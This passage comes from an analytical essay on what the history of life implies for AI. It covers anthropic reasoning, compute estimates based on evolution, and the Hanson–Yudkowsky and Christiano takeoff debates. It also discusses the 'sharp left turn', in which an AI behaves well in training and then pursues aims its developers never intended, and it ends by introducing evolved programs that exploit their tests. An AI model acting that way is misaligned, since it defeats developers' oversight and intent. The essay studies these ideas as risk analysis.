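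Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. All such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most planets or on almost none. SIA instead treats our existence as strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. There would be about 10^1000 times as many observers like us if it did, so our existence multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by that factor. Even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

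SIA favours moderately difficult evolution, or later barriers such as the impossibility of interstellar travel, over the very easiest hypotheses. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it took about 4.5 billion years. If it were common, aliens might have settled Earth before humans appeared. SIA still gives almost no probability to the one-in-10^1000 scenario.

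Many people see this as a reason to distrust SIA. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of living in one. A principle that nearly settles how hard intelligence was to evolve, using hardly any facts about brains, is a weak basis for a forecast about engineering. Someone who rejects SIA has to look in the history of life for evidence that our existence did not guarantee.

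### Clever animals and the timing of evolution

One such kind of evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Human observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they need not share a planet with intelligent octopuses. Under SSA, we can therefore treat octopus intelligence as evidence in the same way as sonar. If we initially thought it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here would make the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

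Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the path from the first nervous systems to animals like octopuses and crows was probably not exceedingly hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Moravec described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times, then returns, grips the bowl with three arms and pulls at the cork with another. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food.

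Even this evidence is not completely free of the bias because, according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems like these animals' evolved only once, in an ancestor they all share. Eyes seem to have evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. The ancestor's nerve cells might likewise have had some obscure property that arose only by extraordinary luck and later allowed brains to become intelligent. Octopus and crow brains may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, much as a program that plays superb chess may be useless for anything else.

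No other lineage reached the human level. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) calls human mental complexity "an evolutionary one-off", like feathers or the elephant's trunk, in reply to religious biologists who consider something like us inevitable. Shulman and Bostrom accept that there is no second example but suggest that we might not see one even if the last step were easy, because the first species to develop technology may occupy the niche and drive its nearest rivals extinct, as humans may have done with the other hominids. If so, the lack of a second example doesn't show whether the last step was easy or hard, since observers would probably find themselves alone in either case.

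The timing of evolution gives some information about that stretch. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the available time. The physicist Brandon Carter argued from this that most planets like Earth probably never produce intelligence. Before looking at the evidence, we have no reason to expect the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. It could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier, so it is probably far longer.

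Carter's method also limits how many very unlikely steps there can have been. Hanson explained why with an analogy. Suppose people each have one hour to pick five locks in turn by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take 1, 10 or 100 hours. Among the successes, these hard locks all take about the same time on average, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes, because anyone who took too long on one would have failed. The time left at the end is also about as long, on average, as the time spent on a hard lock.

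If each of n evolutionary steps normally takes longer than a planet's habitable lifetime, the chance of completing them all in a row by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed, the proportion that finish within the first four-fifths of the available time is therefore about 0.8^n.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
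| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

Our date of arrival is thus strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps but only mild evidence against seven. The model also spaces hard steps hundreds of millions of years apart, so two are very unlikely to fall within the six million years since our line split from the chimpanzees. If there was one hard step in that period, we cannot infer from the timing how hard it was, because a step with odds of one in a thousand and one with odds of one in 10^1000 would leave the same record on the planets where they happened.

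Hard steps also matter less to engineers if they came early, because nobody building AI has to invent the cell or the multicellular animal. Shulman lists three possibilities that the evidence leaves open for later evolution: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there was a hard step between animals such as crows and humans, or our distant ancestor had an unusually extendable nervous system. Under SSA, the record gives the evolutionary argument moderate support. It rules out many of the ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but one extraordinarily lucky step would undermine the argument.

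### Putting a price on evolution

To repeat evolution on a computer, engineers would have to run each candidate brain to test it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take from the number of neurons alive at any one time. They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons. They raised this to 10^25 to cover other animals, and assumed that a computer would have to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year.

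The amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 arithmetical operations for each second of simulated time, and a model with realistic electrical behaviour needs about 1.2 million. More detailed models need thousands of times more, while models that treat groups of neurons together need hundreds of times less. Shulman and Bostrom estimated a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. The bottom of that range looks like a mistake, since the per-neuron figures they list give about 10^34.

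The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take a century to reach even the lowest estimate of the computing power required. Engineers could certainly reduce the computation a great deal by not selecting for resistance to parasites, not repeatedly testing mutations that had always been lethal, and rewarding intelligence directly. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such changes would reduce it by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so they doubted that the computing version of the evolutionary argument succeeds.

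In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate for a widely read forecast of when AI would transform the economy. The forecast, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarizes visually, compares the computing power AI might need with several biological quantities, or "anchors". For the evolution anchor, Cotra used the time since the first neurons, about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 operations per second, or about 10^41 operations over the whole period.

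Shulman and Bostrom's range is in operations per second, so to compare it with Cotra's total, we multiply it by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. With the corrected lower end, it becomes 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 operations. The two estimates nearly agree at the low end, and most of the difference above that comes from assumptions about how much detail a simulated neuron must include.

Nuño Sempere objected in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that counting neurons leaves out the animals' environment. A simulated animal needs something to see, eat and run from, and simulating this could take many orders of magnitude more computation than simulating its brain. Others suggested in reply that simple environments may be enough, and that more efficient simulation could reduce the computation needed by perhaps six orders of magnitude.

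*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review by Ahuja and Schmidt, instead estimates how much computation the available energy could have supported. It starts from the sunlight that reaches Earth and converts energy into operations at the efficiency of a human brain, which gives an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 operations, or of a whole human body, which gives 2 × 10^40. These figures are slightly below Cotra's, but they are hard to reconcile with their starting point. At the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, all the sunlight of a billion years could power something like 10^47 operations. Figures as low as the review's must leave out nearly all of that sunlight, and they depend heavily on how much is left out.

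The selection effect is a deeper problem for any such estimate. Adding up the computation in Earth's history gives the amount used in one successful run. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, an engineer who copied it would need about a million runs on average, which would raise an estimate of 10^41 to 10^47. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises this difficulty for Cotra's figure, which many readers had taken as a conservative upper limit. Cotra herself gave about a 10% chance that the true requirement with 2020 methods was higher.

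### What trained models have cost

Developers have since trained very capable systems with a tiny fraction of that computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10^23 operations. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24, which is 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, according to the French AI safety organisation CeSIA. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

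| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | about 10^23 |
| A human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | about 10^24 |
| Training PaLM | about 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Training Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history (Cotra) | about 10^41 |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as a person's brain performs while growing up. This was about one part in 200 trillion of the computation Cotra attributed to evolution. A later model trained with a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4 would still be 12 orders of magnitude short of that amount.

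Cotra did not expect developers to need close to 10^41 operations, and gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main reason is that she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was closer to 200%. Tripling efficiency every year for five years makes training about 240 times as efficient, but that closes less than three of the 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and the anchor.

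Grok 4 does not match people at everything, so the 5 × 10^26 operations used to train it are not the amount needed for human-level AI, which nobody yet knows. Still, current models can do tasks that take skilled people hours, and their developers built them without repeating anything like evolution's search. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* considers a similar argument about flight, that because evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, engineers might have to breed flying machines from each generation of crashed ones. Engineers built aircraft without doing this. Language models need less search than evolution did partly because gradients correct billions of parameters at once, and partly because a model does not need a body or a lifetime for each trial.

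A large part of it, however, comes from text. Cotra estimated that GPT-3's training data would take a person about 3,000 years to read. People wrote nearly all of it, after evolution had produced their brains and they had worked out the facts, arguments and programs it contains. The year a student needs to learn calculus from a textbook is a poor guide to how long calculus would take to invent. Similarly, the cost of training a model on human writing is the cost of acquiring abilities that people have already developed and recorded, so it is weak evidence of what it would cost to produce intelligence on a planet that had none.

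This borrowing hardly matters for Moravec's and Chalmers's conclusion that AI can be built, since engineers have the text and are entitled to use it. The progress of AI is even better evidence for that conclusion than human evolution is, because our existence guaranteed that evolution had succeeded here but did not guarantee that engineers would. AI's progress is much weaker evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve. If our ancestors crossed some wildly improbable gap, a model trained on human writing may never have had to cross it.

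## Whether the history of life points to a sudden takeoff

Some people also use the gap between apes and humans to forecast what will follow human-level AI. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and the two species still have very similar bodies and brains. Yet humans have landed on the Moon, and wild chimpanzees survive only where humans leave them enough forest. To Yudkowsky, this suggests that a few changes to a mind can greatly increase its abilities, and that an AI could make such a jump very quickly. Others think this history is a poor guide to AI, or expect very fast growth, but shared among many countries and companies.

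In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how to interpret the past and how widely the gains from AI would spread. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was more than 10%.

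### Yudkowsky's case for a jump

Yudkowsky argues that before life began, how common something was depended only on how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Some stars burned longer or brighter than others, but they did not pass these qualities on to new stars. A pattern with 40 bits of optimisation would therefore turn up about once in a trillion samples. The first replicator changed this, because natural selection could build on its better copies.

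In his view, this search mattered far more than the amount of material involved. If somebody had destroyed the first few tonnes of primitive replicators and left a few modern bacteria in their place, the total mass of life would have fallen, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years. The bacteria would soon have made up the lost mass. He concludes that measures of quantity can miss the most important changes, and that nobody could have predicted the replicator by extending earlier trends.

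The human brain was another such break. A beaver builds dams but cannot work out how to build a beehive. Humans can invent an enormous range of things, and language and writing let each generation build on the work of earlier ones.

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) imagines two observers who have watched evolution but never seen intelligence. One, Believer, predicts that talking apes will design things a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The other, Skeptic, answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. Even Believer's boldest guess is that, a billion years from now, brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years.

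The dialogue's point is that a cautious extrapolation can be badly wrong. A reader commented that it shows radical change is possible but not that it is probable, and another comment conceded that the comparison with AI is only an analogy.

Besides the analogy, Yudkowsky's forecast for AI depends on the claim that our ancestors' intelligence kept rising under roughly constant selection pressure, without each improvement taking exponentially longer than the one before. An AI that could rewrite its own optimiser would go further, because it could use each gain in intelligence to find the next one.

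A chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain, and a weak AI would be no better at redesigning itself. Above some threshold of ability, however, each improvement would make further improvements easier to find. Yudkowsky admits in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that such comparisons with the past support qualitative predictions at best.

### How returns determine the speed of a takeoff

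*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the argument as a problem about returns on investment. An AI uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence, and the outcome depends on how much intelligence it gains in return.

He introduces the problem with the first nuclear reactor to go critical, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. The growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

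Yudkowsky uses k to distinguish an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns quickly run out, from a gradual "combustion" that speeds up the whole economy and an "explosion" in which one AI quickly pulls ahead. He doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

For an example of a fizzle, suppose the gain from work is the natural logarithm of the amount of work done. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units. If it adds this gain to its work and repeats the process, it gains 6.915 units, and further rounds barely increase the gain.

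A simple equation covers many of the other possibilities. Let y be an AI's ability to improve AI, starting at 1, and suppose that y grows at the rate dy/dt = y^a. The exponent a combines two effects: a more able AI does more research, but further improvements may be harder to find. The table shows how long each doubling of ability takes.

| Rise in ability | a = ½ | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
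| 1 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.66 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 18.7 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

With a = ½, the solution is y = (1 + t/2)². Ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With a = 1, y = e^t and every doubling takes the same time. With a = 2, y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In practice some physical limit would end this growth, but ability might rise a very long way first.

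Yudkowsky gives an example that behaves like the last column. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then programs running on those computers replace them. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes nine because the programs now think twice as fast, and the third takes four and a half. The total stays under 36 months, however many doublings there are. He doesn't treat this as a forecast, partly because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

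The evolution of human intelligence gives only rough evidence about a. Yudkowsky compares evolution's progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed. If the barrow's speed instead became proportional to the distance it had covered, that distance would grow exponentially. Likewise, if constant selection produced steady gains in ability, an AI that improved itself would have a = 1. For a to equal 2, ability would have to have grown exponentially under constant selection.

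According to Yudkowsky, our ancestors' brains grew at a steady or moderately accelerating pace. They also used more and more energy, and the human brain now uses about a fifth of the body's supply. When a mutation let a brain do the same work with fewer cells, selection could have favoured a smaller brain. Brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must have continued to increase reproductive success.

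This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence soon becomes impossible to improve, but weaker evidence for a sudden explosion. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably intensified as hominids increasingly competed by outthinking one another. The acceleration might therefore come from stronger selection rather than from improvements becoming easier to find. He also accepts that if hominids preferred clever mates, a small difference in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive reward. An AI working on protein folding gets no such reward for being slightly better.

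On this evidence, *a* might well be close to 1. That would still allow a fast takeoff, since exponential growth can mean doubling every ten years or every hour, but we can't infer the doubling time from fossils. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a short one come mostly from computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a mind a million times as fast as ours could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. A program could also improve its code or rent more machines without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. The speed of experiments would limit this advantage, as it limits research in general.

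### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson distrusted this approach because he thought it was too easy to invent a concept such as "optimisation power" and apply it to the distant future, where nothing could show that it was misleading. He preferred ideas that economists had already tried on many cases of growth and innovation.

Hanson also preferred what psychologists call the outside view. People asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to be too optimistic, especially if they imagine the details. They do better if they remember when they finished last year. For the Singularity, Hanson looked at earlier occasions when growth had sped up, and found that long periods of steady exponential growth seemed to be separated by brief transitions.

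| Growth mode | Began | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Human hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

The animal figure is for brain size, and the others are for the human economy. Each mode grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If another transition followed the same pattern, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own forecast was a doubling time of a week to a month, after a transition lasting a few years at most.

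An economy that doubles every month becomes 4,096 times as large in a year. Hanson expected growth this fast to come from emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. A company that needed more skilled workers could buy computers and copy the workers it already had.

Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities. Anyone who can run a mind on a computer can also try to make it faster, larger or better designed, and he expected all of these to be worth more than extra copies. No number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model did not mean he considered it negligible.

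Yudkowsky also thought that past trends might not continue if their causes changed, an objection he took from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the old relationship changed. Similarly, humans drove all the growth in the industrial period, so the trend could change if AIs did research.

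People who take the outside view also disagree about which past cases are similar. Hanson chose farming and industry, while an online critic chose prophecies of a new world and arrived at a success rate of zero. Hanson's table has only three transitions, and estimates of Stone Age output are very uncertain. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next transition would not follow the pattern.

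The two men found one way to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. Hanson argued that if changes in the method of search matter most, growth should have accelerated most when natural selection and human culture began, and next most with the arrival of cells, sex, writing and science. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells, filament-shaped bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction among such cells, and many-celled animals. Perhaps two of the five fitted the prediction. Human history did not fit it well either. Few early farmers could read, so writing can hardly have caused farming, and Hanson thought industry owed more to networks of specialists than to the scientific way of thinking.

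Yudkowsky answered that the size of a population is a bad measure of how fast it is evolving. If a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy, the number of wolves may fall as the new kind replaces the old, because the supply of rabbits is limited. He would rather measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones when conditions change.

This defence is reasonable, but if the theory makes no clear prediction about the fossil record, the fossil record cannot support it. Hanson asked what other data Yudkowsky had. However, Hanson's growth modes describe a pattern without explaining it, so they cannot show whether an AI that redesigns itself would continue the pattern or end it.

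### Kurzweil's continuous acceleration

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that evolution has been accelerating since life began, because each stage uses the products of earlier stages to create the next. He sees this as one continuous process, with no break or separate modes. DNA gave evolution a reliable way to store its results. Brains later allowed animals to learn within a lifetime, and humans went on to create technology. Kurzweil thinks the growth of computing power continues this acceleration and will lead to a Singularity in about 2045.

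Yudkowsky describes questioning Kurzweil in 2001 about his graph of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The graph continued along the same curve even after an ordinary computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the arrival of such minds would not change the curve. Kurzweil answered that the curve would continue because of machine intelligence.

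His answer depends on chips becoming harder to improve at the same rate as their designers become more capable. That could happen, but only by coincidence. Moore's law describes how fast human engineers have improved chips, so engineers who work much faster should produce a different curve.

The idea of an acceleration lasting billions of years also depends on which events a writer counts. Hanson's five fossil events happened about 3.8, 3.5, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 billion years ago. The gaps between them are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years, so the longest is the second, not the first. People know more about recent events and tend to consider them more important, which makes any list of milestones more crowded towards the present. A speed-up during human history is much easier to establish than a single law of acceleration that covers both bacteria and computers.

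### One project or many

If AI improves very quickly, the improvement could happen in one laboratory or across the whole economy. The history of life supports both possibilities, depending on how easily innovations spread.

When our ancestors evolved better brains, chimpanzees could not acquire the new genes, so the advantage accumulated within one lineage. But people could copy farming and industry from their neighbours, and Hanson noted that the groups that started these changes gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison using China, whose economy was then growing by about 8% a year, compared with 3% for Australia's. China could grow faster because it was importing knowledge that other countries had produced.

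Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build still better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of everyone else. It seemed as well placed as any small group to become dominant by improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, while the rest of the world gradually adopted its ideas. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

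Yudkowsky doubted that AI projects would share their gains in this way. Their designs might differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another, and their owners might keep the best methods secret. He also thought Engelbart's tools were the wrong comparison, because an AI could change the part of itself that does the inventing, while a computer mouse does not change its user's brain.

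Since 2008, AI has developed more as Hanson expected in this respect. Most leading language models use versions of one published design, the transformer, and competing companies have often matched each other's advances within months. Yudkowsky's argument was about a later period, when AI systems do most of the research. A company could then keep its most capable system for internal use, and its rivals would have nothing to copy. A six-month lead would matter little if ability doubled every two years, but it would amount to six doublings if ability doubled every month.

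### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether we can learn anything about AI from the step from chimpanzees to humans. He pointed out that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which requires rather different abilities from developing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Because evolution was not selecting for those abilities, fairly simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could have gone unused for millions of years.

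AI developers try to produce useful systems, so if a simple change would make a model much better at programming, some company is likely to find it early, when models are still weak and the gain is correspondingly small. By the time anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, a slightly worse one should already have had a large effect. Christiano expects the transformation to be gradual by the standards of the debate, though still very fast. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

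Suppose a breeder selects dogs for size for a hundred generations and then tests their sense of smell for the first time. Some simple change might improve it greatly, because nobody has been looking for one. If the breeder had been selecting for smell all along, the dogs would already have the easy improvements. In Christiano's view, evolution before humans was like the breeder selecting for size, because it wasn't selecting for the ability to develop technology, while AI developers are like a breeder who selects for smell from the start.

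This objection greatly weakens the inference from human evolution to sudden jumps in AI. It also gives reason to doubt that selection on our ancestors was constant in the relevant sense. The total pressure may have stayed the same while a growing share of it favoured intelligence and culture.

However, developers do not select directly for everything that matters. They train a language model largely to predict text and then reward it for completing tasks they can check. They could overlook an ability that matters for AI research but hardly affects performance in this training, much as evolution did not select apes for the ability to do science. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for abilities that companies measure and sell than for those nobody has thought to test. How smooth progress will be also depends on whether the useful changes are small. If one missing component separates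 a poor researcher from an excellent one, developers might find it sooner than blind selection would, but its discovery would still cause a jump.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Nate Soares proposed another version of the jump. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares expects that some AI will eventually be able to apply its abilities far outside the situations it was trained on, and will quickly master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and worries that the AI's good behaviour will not carry over to these new situations along with its abilities.

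Human evolution is his main illustration. Brains that evolved on the savannah turned out to be able to build rockets. But our desires did not stay tied to reproductive success, and people now use contraception to have sex without having children. An AI might similarly learn to behave well in training and then, once it has many more options, pursue aims its developers never intended.

Pope's 2023 reply offers a different explanation of the human jump. Animals learn a huge amount within their lifetimes, but nearly all of it used to disappear when they died. In its account, once humans could pass on what they had learned, the results of this existing ability to learn began to accumulate.

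Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and inherits a fraction f of what the last generation knew. Over time, the total settles at 1/(1 − f), which is one unit if f is zero, 10 if it is 90%, and 100 if it is 99%. A modest improvement in teaching, from 90% to 99%, would therefore eventually multiply human knowledge by ten, even if nobody's brain improved.

Pope argues that AI has no comparable untapped reserve. Gradient descent stores what a network learns directly in its parameters, which developers can copy perfectly. Training doesn't shape a learner over thousands of generations while losing what each one learns, as evolution did with other animals. Because AI doesn't face this obstacle, he sees no reason to expect it to make the same kind of leap by removing it. He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, since AI systems could still speed up AI research or seek out new training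 data that would make them more capable.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2023 that Pope had explained one sharp turn without showing that others cannot happen. He argued that humans took that turn because they became capable enough to use a much better way of improving, and that AI systems might also find one without repeating the history of human culture.

Pope's comparison may also have a gap. A language model keeps what it learns in training, but it may lose most of what it works out during later use. A million copies could solve a million problems without any copy learning from the others. If developers found a reliable way to combine these lessons, AI systems would gain something very like culture, and they could share it much faster than people do. In the calculation above, f would rise from near zero to near one for a large part of their learning.

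Pope's explanation still improves on the simple claim that slightly better brains caused an enormous jump. It identifies what changed, so researchers can watch for new ways that AI systems keep and share what they learn. Developers would probably introduce such methods in stages, testing each one, because a system that remembers its work is useful even if its memory is poor. A gradual increase is therefore more likely than it was for our ancestors. But the calculation also shows that steady progress in retaining knowledge can have very uneven results. Raising retention from 98% to 99% doubles the total, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% increases the total by only 2%.

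### What the pace of AI can tell us

Companies now use AI in their research, so recursive self-improvement is no longer only a matter of analogy. As AI does more of this work, each doubling of ability should take less time than the one before if a is greater than 1.

An acceleration alone would not establish this, however. Companies have been spending more on chips and researchers, which can speed up progress without any feedback from AI. People can also improve software a great deal without help from the programs they are improving. According to Yudkowsky, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating about 500 points higher than that of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, while using about a fifth of the computing power. A 500-point gap means that the stronger player should score about 95% of the points. Human programmers made this improvement over roughly a decade,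 without a takeoff.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop already operating, and it fits a jump less well than the gradual change that Hanson and Christiano expected. AI could still be having a smaller effect. If it made research 50% faster, two years of progress would take 16 months, which would matter a great deal to a company but fall short of a doubling.

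The history of life also doesn't show that the feedback loop in AI research will stay weak. When Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of their reactor in small steps, the neutron level rose and levelled off after every step except the last, when it kept climbing. Fermi knew this would happen because he understood uranium well enough to calculate k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI research.

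Yudkowsky therefore treats the absence of an explosion so far as a reason to give any particular advance a low chance of starting one. Even a low chance adds up over many advances. For example, if each advance had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of the next 50 would start an explosion would be about 64%. The history of life provides no way to estimate the real chance per advance.

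## Experiments with evolution in computers

Researchers can't rerun the history of life on Earth to see how much depended on luck, but they can run evolution in a computer as often as they like, change one condition at a time and record every ancestor. Some release self-copying programs into a computer's memory to see what evolves. Others choose a task and use an evolutionary search to breed whatever performs it best. AI companies now use this method on their own software.

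### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described Tierra, a world of self-copying programs. Ray, an ecologist, treated processor time as the programs' energy and memory as their living space. The programs shared a memory of 60,000 instructions and took short turns on the processor. When the memory was 80% full, the system began removing programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors.

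Ray wrote the first program himself. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except find its own beginning and end, reserve an empty block of memory and copy itself there. The system occasionally altered an instruction during copying. Ray set no goal, so a variant's fitness depended only on how well it copied itself among the other programs.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions the system executed. One arose when a single change made the marker at the start of the copying routine identical to the marker at the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. Tierran programs could run but not overwrite their neighbours' code, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine. With only 45 instructions to copy, it outcompeted its host.

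When parasites became so common that few hosts were within reach, many parasites died without reproducing, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts evolved resistance, which a 51-instruction parasite later overcame. Other programs began to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Some of the closely related programs that remained came to depend on their neighbours to reproduce, and 27-instruction cheats then invaded these groups.

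Ray did not design any of these strategies, and nothing in Tierra could plan one. This is good evidence that copying and competition can produce exploitation without anything intending it. But Ray's rules still mattered a great deal. If he had stopped programs from running one another's code, this kind of parasite could not have existed.

### How complex functions evolved in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used a similar system, Avida, to study how random mutation and selection can build something complicated. The ancestor of every population was a program of 50 instructions that could only copy itself. Each population began with 3,600 copies of this program and ran for about 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's generation time.

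Avida also let programs earn extra processor time by performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. To perform EQU, a program had to compare two strings and output a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 everywhere else. The shortest program the researchers could write for this had 19 instructions.

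They then changed which operations earned a reward.

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations with no intermediate rewards failed to evolve EQU even though they tried more designs, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations were rewarded. As with the row of switches, partial progress earned no credit. But no particular intermediate step was essential. The researchers tried removing the reward for each simpler operation and for each pair of them, and in every case at least one population in ten still evolved EQU.

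Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions, 35 of which were needed for EQU. Of those 111 steps, 45 were improvements, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had made the next one valuable. Only two individuals carried the harmful mutation without EQU. Evolution can therefore get past a small drop in fitness if a lucky mutation arrives before the carriers die out.

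A sceptic might object that the researchers made success likely by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that Darwin's theory requires such steps, and that the experiment confirmed this. Both points are fair. Avida shows that blind selection can build a complex function when the steps leading to it are rewarded, but the researchers set up those rewards. The experiment does not show how often such steps are rewarded in nature, or in an economy of competing AI systems.

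### Programs that exploited the test

An evolving program is rewarded for passing a test, even if it does not do what the test's author wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of what can result.

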